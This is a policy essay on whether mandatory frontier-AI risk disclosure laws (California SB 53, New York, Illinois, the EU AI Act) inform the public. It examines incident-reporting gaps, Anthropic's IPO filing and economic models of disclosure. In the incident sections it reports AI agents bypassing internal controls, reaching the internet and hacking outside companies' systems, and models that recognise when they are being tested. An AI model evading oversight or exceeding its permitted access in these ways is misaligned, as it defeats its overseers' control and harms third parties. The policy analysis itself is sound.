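# Does Mandatory Disclosure of Frontier AI Risks Inform the Public and Policymakers?

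## What required disclosure is supposed to achieve

Mandatory disclosure laws require AI developers to publish, or report to an authority, some of what they know about their systems' dangers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now impose such requirements on the companies that build the most capable models. Until recently, those companies mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and when. Lawmakers expect the public and government to respond better to the dangers if they know more about them. That is plausible, but it assumes a lot about how people read warnings.

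Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take very large amounts of data and computation to train and can power many different products. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. California's law defines them as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, but newer models have since surpassed both. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, and much of the reasoning behind California's current law comes from the report.

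Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran, the dangers they found and the safeguards they added. Bommasani and colleagues quote several from 2025 that show how companies disclose risks. In February Anthropic wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need a stricter class of safeguards, meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The companies were unsure whether their models were dangerous, and readers have to judge how much weight to give that uncertainty.

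The laws also cover three narrower kinds of document. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. California requires a transparency report when a company deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. An incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused serious harm or nearly done so.

Three dangers dominate these documents: that a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, that someone uses it for a large cyberattack or it carries one out itself, and that it acts in ways its operators can no longer control. Anthropic's draft for a federal law covers the same three. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage,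 in one of these ways. In mid-2025, Bommasani and colleagues still classed the evidence for all three as unclear but growing, unlike the evidence for scams or biased outputs, where the harm was already established. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, has since reported that models have discovered and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorization.

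Developers know more about the risks of their models than anyone outside. They have the model before release, choose and run the tests, and know what went into the training. Outsiders can examine a released model, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. They also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about safeguards and 15% for information about what happens once people use the models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an information deficit between industry and government, and gives the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation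 models.

Although developers know more than others, Bommasani and colleagues say that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new. A disclosure law can at best pass on what the developer has found out.

### Evidence for later policy

The California Report's case for transparency starts from what an international panel of experts had called the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues propose that a government that cannot yet say which safeguards to require can still require companies to disclose what they have found, and use that evidence to write later rules. They call transparency "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" and list three official uses for the information: buying AI systems with due care,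 judging whether current safety practice calls for further rules, and directing scarce enforcement staff to the right companies.

Soon afterward, in July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was amending his Senate Bill 53 along the lines of the recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The California Legislature states in the findings of the enacted law, *California SB 53* (2025), that reporting enables the government to monitor, assess and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

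The historical support for required disclosure comes from tobacco and energy, not from AI. Cigarette makers confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but their cases show that concealment by the best-informed party can delay a response for decades. It is less clear whether compulsory publication would have solved the problem, since independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were in print by the 1950s and the companies still clouded public understanding. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that someone independent has to check the claims.

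They also respond to critics who warn of "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness as a substitute for any real change. They argue that public disclosure lets governments, journalists, campaigners and academics hold companies to account together, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use what they receive. This is reasonable, but it moves most of the burden from the companies that publish the disclosures to the people who read them.

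By November 2026 California had begun to consider the firmer rules that were meant to follow disclosure. A panel of experts that Newsom convened recommended independent audits, emergency shutdown orders and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The plan appears to be working, but the panel met after high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents, and it is hard to tell how much the published documents added to what the attacks had already made obvious.

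### From test to action

For a disclosure to do any good, five things have to happen.

1. The developer looks for the risk, with a test capable of finding it.
2. The developer reports the result, along with enough about the test for others to interpret it.
3. Somebody reads the report.
4. The reader judges it correctly.
5. The reader acts on that judgment, or passes it to somebody who can.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, information about a real danger would get from the laboratory to a decision only about a third of the time. Doing one step well can't make up for failing at another. If a test misses the danger, a clear report of its results will only give people false reassurance.

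Bommasani and colleagues note new evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test may understate what a model would do in ordinary use. They also ask developers to report how long outside evaluators had with the model, who paid them and what they were free to publish, because people may otherwise take the mere existence of a test as an assurance of safety. A law can compel a company to test and publish, but it cannot make a citizen or a senator read a long technical document, let alone understand it.

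### Who reads, and for what

The public includes readers with very different powers. Warning labels are usually justified as helping ordinary citizens decide whether to buy a product, but that justification is weak for the dangers at issue here. A smoker who believes the warning can stop smoking, but, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, an individual cannot opt out of the society-wide effects of AI. Somebody who avoids a chatbot is no safer from a stranger who uses it to attack a power grid. Citizens can act on a disclosure mostly through politics, by voting, complaining, or supporting or opposing a rule.

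To write rules, legislators need to know whether a danger is common to the industry or specific to one company, and whether voluntary safeguards are working. Regulators need more detail because they may have to question a particular test or respond to a particular incident. Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body handling this information must have the security to protect sensitive material, the technical competence to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow. An agency without it could receive every report on time and still learn nothing from them.

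Most people will never open a system card, so they depend on journalists, researchers, campaigners and officials to read it and pass on what it says. Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure to be public in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training only to government, but would share evidence about risks and safeguards with government, selected outside experts, and other developers that contribute information of their own. The disagreement is about which risk is worse. Publishing a detailed account of a model's help with weapons could help somebody build one, but outsiders cannot check a report that only officials see.

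### What it means to be informed

Here, readers are informed if their beliefs are calibrated, meaning that they think a harm is about as likely as the evidence indicates. Bommasani and colleagues also use this term when they ask for enough detail about pre-release tests to keep public understanding "calibrated".

An invented example shows what this demands. Suppose that 5% of new models have some dangerous capability. A test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm in 10% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the capability and the test flags 40 of them. Of the 950 harmless models it flags 95. So there are 135 positive results, of which 40 are correct:

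P(dangerous | positive) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

Of the 865 models the test clears, 10 are dangerous, so a negative result leaves about a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. A positive result means the chance is about 30%. Disclosing a positive result fails to inform a reader whose estimate stays at 5%, and it misinforms one whose estimate jumps to 90%, even though every word of the disclosure is true.

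These probabilities also depend heavily on the test's error rates. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, the same positive result would warrant a probability of about 81% that the model is dangerous. If it were 40%, the probability would be less than 10%. A developer who reports only that the model "triggered" a test, without saying how often harmless models do so, leaves readers unable to tell these situations apart. Similarly, if models that recognize the test behave well and the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, a negative result should lower the reader's estimate only to about 3%.

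Good disclosure does not necessarily make people more worried. In the example, 13.5% of results are positive and raise the warranted belief sharply, while the rest are negative and lower it a little, so the average over all models stays at 5%. Readers who started from the right figure and understood every result would be no more worried overall, but they would worry more about the models that tested positive and less about the others. If readers started with too low a figure, their average should rise, so a survey that finds more concern after a disclosure is not enough to tell whether the disclosure worked.

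Alarm is fear or worry that risk information causes, whether or not the evidence warrants it. Hype is an inflated belief in a system's power or importance. A warning can produce hype because a model that could help design a weapon also sounds very capable. Whether readers act on a warning may depend on its efficacy information, which explains what can be done about the danger and who can do it.

Real cases lack the exact numbers in the example. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts placed the gravest risks decades away while others thought societal-scale harm was possible within months, so researchers can't compare a reader's estimate with a known true value. They can still check whether readers understood what the developer found and whether their beliefs moved in the right direction by a defensible amount.

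Opinion polls mostly measure whether people support required disclosure, not what they expect it to achieve. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 US adults favoured requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) breaks this down into 54.8% who strongly supported the requirement and 34.4% who supported it. Support was similar in both parties, at 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

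The exact 89% deserves some caution because the question mentioned no cost and offered only four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, with no "not sure" option. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a research review, that survey results depend heavily on how questions are framed. Still, support is so high that a majority would probably remain if the question were worded differently.

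Public support for disclosure does not show that the rule informs anyone, because people can be worried, distrustful and strongly in favour of disclosure without knowing what a company has disclosed. Between 85% and 90% of the same respondents were at least somewhat concerned about each of the three dangers, and only 9% thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to protect the public. Yet when Verasight asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine the safety of a model then in dispute, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

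A law can also be effective despite being unpopular. Bommasani and colleagues note that 65% of Americans opposed mandatory seat belt laws in a 1984 poll, and that the US road safety agency credits seat belts with saving over 8,900 lives a year. The agency could measure the effect of seat belts by counting deaths. The equivalent test for a disclosure law is to compare people's beliefs before and after they read a disclosure with what the evidence in it warrants.

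## What the laws require and what developers publish

The new laws require large developers to publish their safety plans and a summary of their tests on each new model. Developers report incidents, and the dangers of models they use in-house, to an authority that keeps the details confidential, so the public mostly can't read the incident reports.

The other state laws are modeled on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, and Mondaq (2026) reports that it uses California's thresholds and much of the same language. Illinois followed in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according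 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the capacity to cause large-scale harm. Its obligations are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Companies can choose not to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act.

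| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
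| What the public sees | Frontier AI framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only an authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
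| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

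The penalties differ more than the duties do. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). At that rate, a fine of three percent of a year's sales would be about $2.4 billion, while California's maximum fine of $1 million would equal six or seven minutes of revenue.

### What the public sees

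Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. For most developers, the report need only include the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Only a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company with little revenue could therefore release an exceptionally capable model and comply without disclosing any test results.

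Even for large developers, SB 53 requires only a summary. It doesn't require the figures a reader needs to interpret a result, such as how often the test misses a dangerous model or flags a harmless one. A good system card already contains much more than the law requires. The California Legislature encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but does not require them.

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous, the safeguards they apply beyond those thresholds, their use of outside assessors, and their protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that are needed to run the model). The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, but faces a penalty if it doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty gives the framework some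 force but also encourages vague drafting, since promising a particular test before every release creates a legal risk that promising "appropriate evaluation" avoids. In the Carnegie report on implementing the law, Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This may be one of the more useful provisions for lay readers. Judging the quality of a biological-weapons test takes expertise, but a reporter can compare two versions of a policy, see that a commitment has disappeared, and read the company's reason.

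A developer may redact the published versions where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. When the science is unsettled, a company can therefore be badly wrong about its model without breaking the law.

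The laws also cover a narrow range of harms. In all three states a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California excludes losses in share value and harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. Fraud and biased decisions generally fall outside these definitions, although they already affect people and the evidence for them is stronger. Someone who read only the required documents would therefore learn mostly about the dangers that are hardest to measure.

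### What only officials see

Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, for instance to write code or help with research on its successor. In California, a large developer must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the Public Records Act. The California Legislature's stated reason is that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

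Legislators don't automatically see these reports either. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but neither has to. Legislators are guaranteed only an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. California's is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Because so few companies are above the thresholds, any description detailed enough to inform legislators could identify the company, and a count of incidents alone would give them little help in writing rules.

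SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, including those with authority over them. The provisions don't cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Employees can sue over retaliation, but members of the public can't sue a company for failing to publish what the law requires, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

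This secrecy leaves the public dependent on the competence of a few offices. For example, anyone may report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Office only has to review reports from developers.

### Incidents the definitions miss

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic later reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A September 2026 explainer by CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, describes both cases. They seem to be the kind of event that incident reporting is for, but it is far from clear that California's law required a report of either.

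SB 53 defines four critical safety incidents:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

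A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion meets none of the first three descriptions. A company's lawyers could defend either answer on whether it meets the fourth. It could if the agents deceived their developer while getting around its controls, but hacking a third party does not in itself deceive the developer, and someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

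The state definition leaves an even clearer gap for the theft of model weights. If a criminal group or a foreign government copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt.

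Developers in New York and Illinois will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the three states cover nearly the same four categories of incident. The 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel has proposed for California would also speed up reporting without broadening it, unless the state also widens its definition of an incident. Ziosi expects incidents to become more frequent and consequential as capabilities improve, and calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious ones.

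The laws also differ in when the reporting period begins. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to postpone the deadline by keeping an internal investigation open, but none of these rules helps if the developer never looks at its logs.

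### The federal position

CNA reported that, as of mid-September 2026, US developers had no broad legal obligation to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply to more familiar harms. Every state requires companies to notify people of certain breaches of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A privately held developer that discovers alarming behaviour in its own laboratory may fall under none of these laws.

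Members of Congress have introduced bills that would change this. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, which is much closer to the events of July than the state definitions are. Another proposal would let the secretary of commerce seek evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS nonetheless sees signs of agreement on published safety frameworks, which also appear in state bills such as Michigan's.

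The state laws leave room for a federal one. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Illinois would also require equivalent third-party audits. If Congress overrode the state laws with a weaker standard, it could eliminate the incident reports, audits and whistleblower channels. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that even California's law is too weak to be a national standard, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

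### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law requires disclosure for a different reason, to protect people who buy shares. A company going public in the United States files a public registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission that must describe the material factors that make an investment risky.

Anthropic filed its S-1 in late October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which went public earlier in the year, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts Anthropic's risk section at more than 70,000 words, which would take most people over four hours to read.

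Beyond ordinary business risks, Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale, and that AI's contribution to its own development could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports warnings that flaws could pass from one model to its successors and be hard to detect, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

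Some of this overlaps with the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, which SB 53 keeps confidential. In its public S-1, for example, the company says it regards the automation of its own research as a danger. But the S-1 contains general warnings, while the confidential summaries should contain assessments of particular systems.

Readers can't easily tell from the S-1 how likely Anthropic thinks any of these outcomes are. Most of its warnings are that something "could" happen and "could adversely affect our business", and it lists existential risk alongside the loss of key staff. The law encourages this because investors can sue over a material omission from a registration statement, while adding a page of warnings has little downside for the company. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a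 wide range of risks. If a company would include a warning whether the probability was one in ten or one in ten thousand, readers can't learn much from it about how likely the outcome is.

The S-1 also presents danger as a risk to investors. Harm to strangers matters there because it could lead to lawsuits, regulation and damage to Anthropic's reputation. The filing includes the possibility that another company's accident could cause a public backlash against the whole industry. That risk is relevant to shareholders, but a filing written for investors is an odd place for the public to learn about it.

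Readers had opposite impressions. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a governance issue for society. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound like a normal company. Press reports also disagreed on the facts. IBTimes UK reported that the passage on blackmail concerned advanced future systems and that Anthropic was not alleging such behaviour by Claude today. *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, a short Russian summary in Kommersant, presented blackmail as something the models had already done. The Kommersant article also mentions that four Anthropic models had reached the internet and broken into outside sites, and that one of them obtained administrator access and read a user's personal information. A record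 of past incidents like this is more useful to readers than a longer list of possible ones.

The warnings did not deter investors. The Business Times reported on November 18 that Anthropic had priced its shares at $83, above the target range of $70 to $78, after investors at its roadshow sought several times the number of shares on offer. Investors may have understood the warnings and taken the danger seriously but still paid a high price, because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however many other people a catastrophe harms.

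### Why voluntary disclosure falls short

If readers were suspicious enough of silence, legislators would not need to require disclosure. This is the "unravelling" argument, which Sanford Grossman set out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose five developers each have one model, with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each developer knows its own score. It can prove the score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants readers to believe that its model is as safe as possible. Readers know all this except which developer has which score.

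If every developer is silent, readers assume each has the average score, which is 3, so the developers with scores of 4 and 5 do better by publishing. Readers can then work out that the silent developers have scores of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. That leaves scores of 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes. Only the developer with a 1 is still silent, and readers can identify its score as clearly as if it had published a report.

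Every step depends on readers treating silence as bad news. Let a share *n* of them be naive, so that they go on assuming a score of 3 for any developer that publishes nothing, while the others reason correctly. When only the two least safe models remain undisclosed, the average belief about a silent developer is

3*n* + 1.5(1 − *n*) = 1.5 + 1.5*n*

The developer with a score of 2 gains from silence if readers' average estimate of a silent developer's score is above 2, which happens when *n*, the share of naive readers, is greater than one third. If half the readers are naive, the estimate is 2.25. The developers with scores of 3, 4 and 5 still publish, but the other two stay silent, and readers on average overrate both. Voluntary disclosure can therefore appear to work because most companies publish, even though it fails for the models that matter most.

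Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested almost this game in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or sent nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they were sent nothing. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold the less favourable numbers.

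Receivers became more sceptical after repeated feedback on how their guesses compared with the truth. Participants guessed abstract numbers for small sums of money, so the size of the effect won't apply to AI. But the role of feedback makes the result more worrying for AI, because someone who infers nothing from a missing safety report will seldom learn what it would have contained.

Other assumptions of the argument also fail for frontier AI. Readers often can't verify a published result, and they can't tell whether a silent company found something bad, didn't test, or has a legitimate security reason for withholding the details. In 2025 the California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient".

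The Foundation Model Transparency Index is consistent with this. The average score in its December 2025 edition, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall probably reflects tougher criteria. The range is more telling. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. If unravelling worked, companies would have disclosed more to avoid the embarrassment of such a low score.

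### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

The best-known argument against mandatory disclosure is that a firm has more reason to look for dangers if it can keep bad results to itself. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell make this argument in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). They agree that once a firm has information about a danger, consumers are better off if it must disclose it, but they conclude that society could do better overall with voluntary disclosure.

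To see how, suppose that an optional test of a new model costs a developer $2 million, and that good and bad results are equally likely. Publishing a good result is worth $10 million in extra business, publishing a bad one loses $10 million, and readers do not penalize a company that publishes nothing. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can publish a good result and bury a bad one:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = +3

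It runs the test. If it has to publish either result, the sum changes:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 2 = −2

When disclosure is compulsory, the developer does not run the test, so nobody knows whether the model is dangerous and the public learns no more than before. Under the voluntary rule, the developer of a dangerous model would at least know about the danger and might quietly fix it.

The example ignores any benefit to the developer from knowing the truth. A company that fears a disaster, a lawsuit or the loss of its staff may test anyway. Polinsky and Shavell find that the difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes regardless of fault. The firm then pays for the harm whether or not it publishes. Frontier developers in the United States do not face a general rule of strict liability.

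The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. SB 53 does so only partly. A large developer must have a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and must follow it. But the law does not name a test, and the developer decides how thoroughly to test. The duty to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risks from internal use has the same weakness, since a company that does fewer assessments has less to send. The EU's Act goes further by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

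It is not known whether the Californian rule has led any developer to test less. A reduction would be hard to detect, because system cards don't list the tests a company decided not to run. It would more likely affect new or experimental evaluations than standard ones, because outsiders would notice if a standard one were missing.

### Checking what developers publish

The first documents under SB 53 build on frameworks that were already thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or state the capability level at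 which they would pause development. The criteria are demanding and come from older industries, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. But readers often couldn't tell from these frameworks what a company would do if a test went badly.

California's law does not require companies to do much better. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles of AI governance, such as safety and accountability, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the regime "foundational but limited". Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

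Ziosi is more hopeful and describes the law as a "trust but verify" arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. But the Carnegie report also concludes that California needs to strengthen the organizations that would do the checking. Its contributors' later jobs suggest that qualified people are scarce. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

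Illinois's SB 315 has the most concrete provisions. Its engrossed text requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable so that the state can process them.

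These audits check compliance rather than safety, so a developer could pass by faithfully following an undemanding framework. But the section that the auditor has to examine also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a determined auditor could compare the published account of a test with the internal results, which no outsider can do with a system card alone.

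## How the form of a disclosure affects understanding

An audit can confirm that a published account of a test is accurate, but it can't make anyone read or understand it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the American law professors who are the best-known critics of disclosure laws, think people mostly don't read or understand disclosures. If the same is true of frontier AI, better system cards would do little to help the public directly.

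### The case against required disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require disclosure. They also surveyed research on whether such rules work, especially for loans, consent to medical treatment and the small print of contracts. They concluded that required disclosure regularly fails because too many steps have to go right. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and apply it to a decision they may never have faced.

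Ben-Shahar and Schneider later expanded the article into a book. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarizes the book's argument that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the book, repeats some of its examples. A typical mortgage closing involves 49 disclosure documents, and even the judge Richard Posner admitted that he signed his own without reading them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider it sensible not to read them, since anyone who read every disclosure would have little time for anything else. Each new disclosure also takes attention away from the others.

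Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that shortening disclosures, the obvious remedy, doesn't make a complicated decision simpler. A loan's annual percentage rate expresses its cost in one number, but it doesn't help a borrower decide whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in return for a cheaper loan. They also expect lawmakers to lengthen any short form as new problems come up. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, simplified it in 1980, and faced the same complaints again after the financial crisis.

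The evidence for loans and medical consent is strong, but the general conclusion goes too far. Bubb cites a study of salad dressing sales before and after 1990, when the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Producers had usually labelled only their low-fat dressings. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, so some shoppers must have used the labels.

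Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves accept that very simple information can work, citing the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants display in their windows. Bubb adds that similar schemes did badly elsewhere. In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A, and in New York a restaurant's score in one year had little correlation with its later scores. A letter grade for an AI model's safety would be just as easy to read, but no inspection yet exists that could justify the grade.

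Ben-Shahar and Schneider also set a high standard for success. They accept that some disclosures improve people's understanding, but count them as failures if readers still don't understand enough to decide well. This is a fair standard for a borrower who has to choose a loan. A voter reading about a frontier model has no comparable choice, and may only need to know whether the danger is real, roughly how large it is and what someone proposes to do about it. That is a lower standard, though system cards could still fail to meet it.

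### Readers who act for others

The usual reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that most people don't need to read a disclosure if someone competent reads it for them. *Transparently Opaque*, an article on insurance law, counts academics, journalists and consumer organizations among the intended users of financial disclosures because they can act for consumers. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts of the Wharton School argues that requiring accountants to certify company accounts probably reduces fraud, and that publishing the accounts helps investors and the government take dishonest companies to court.

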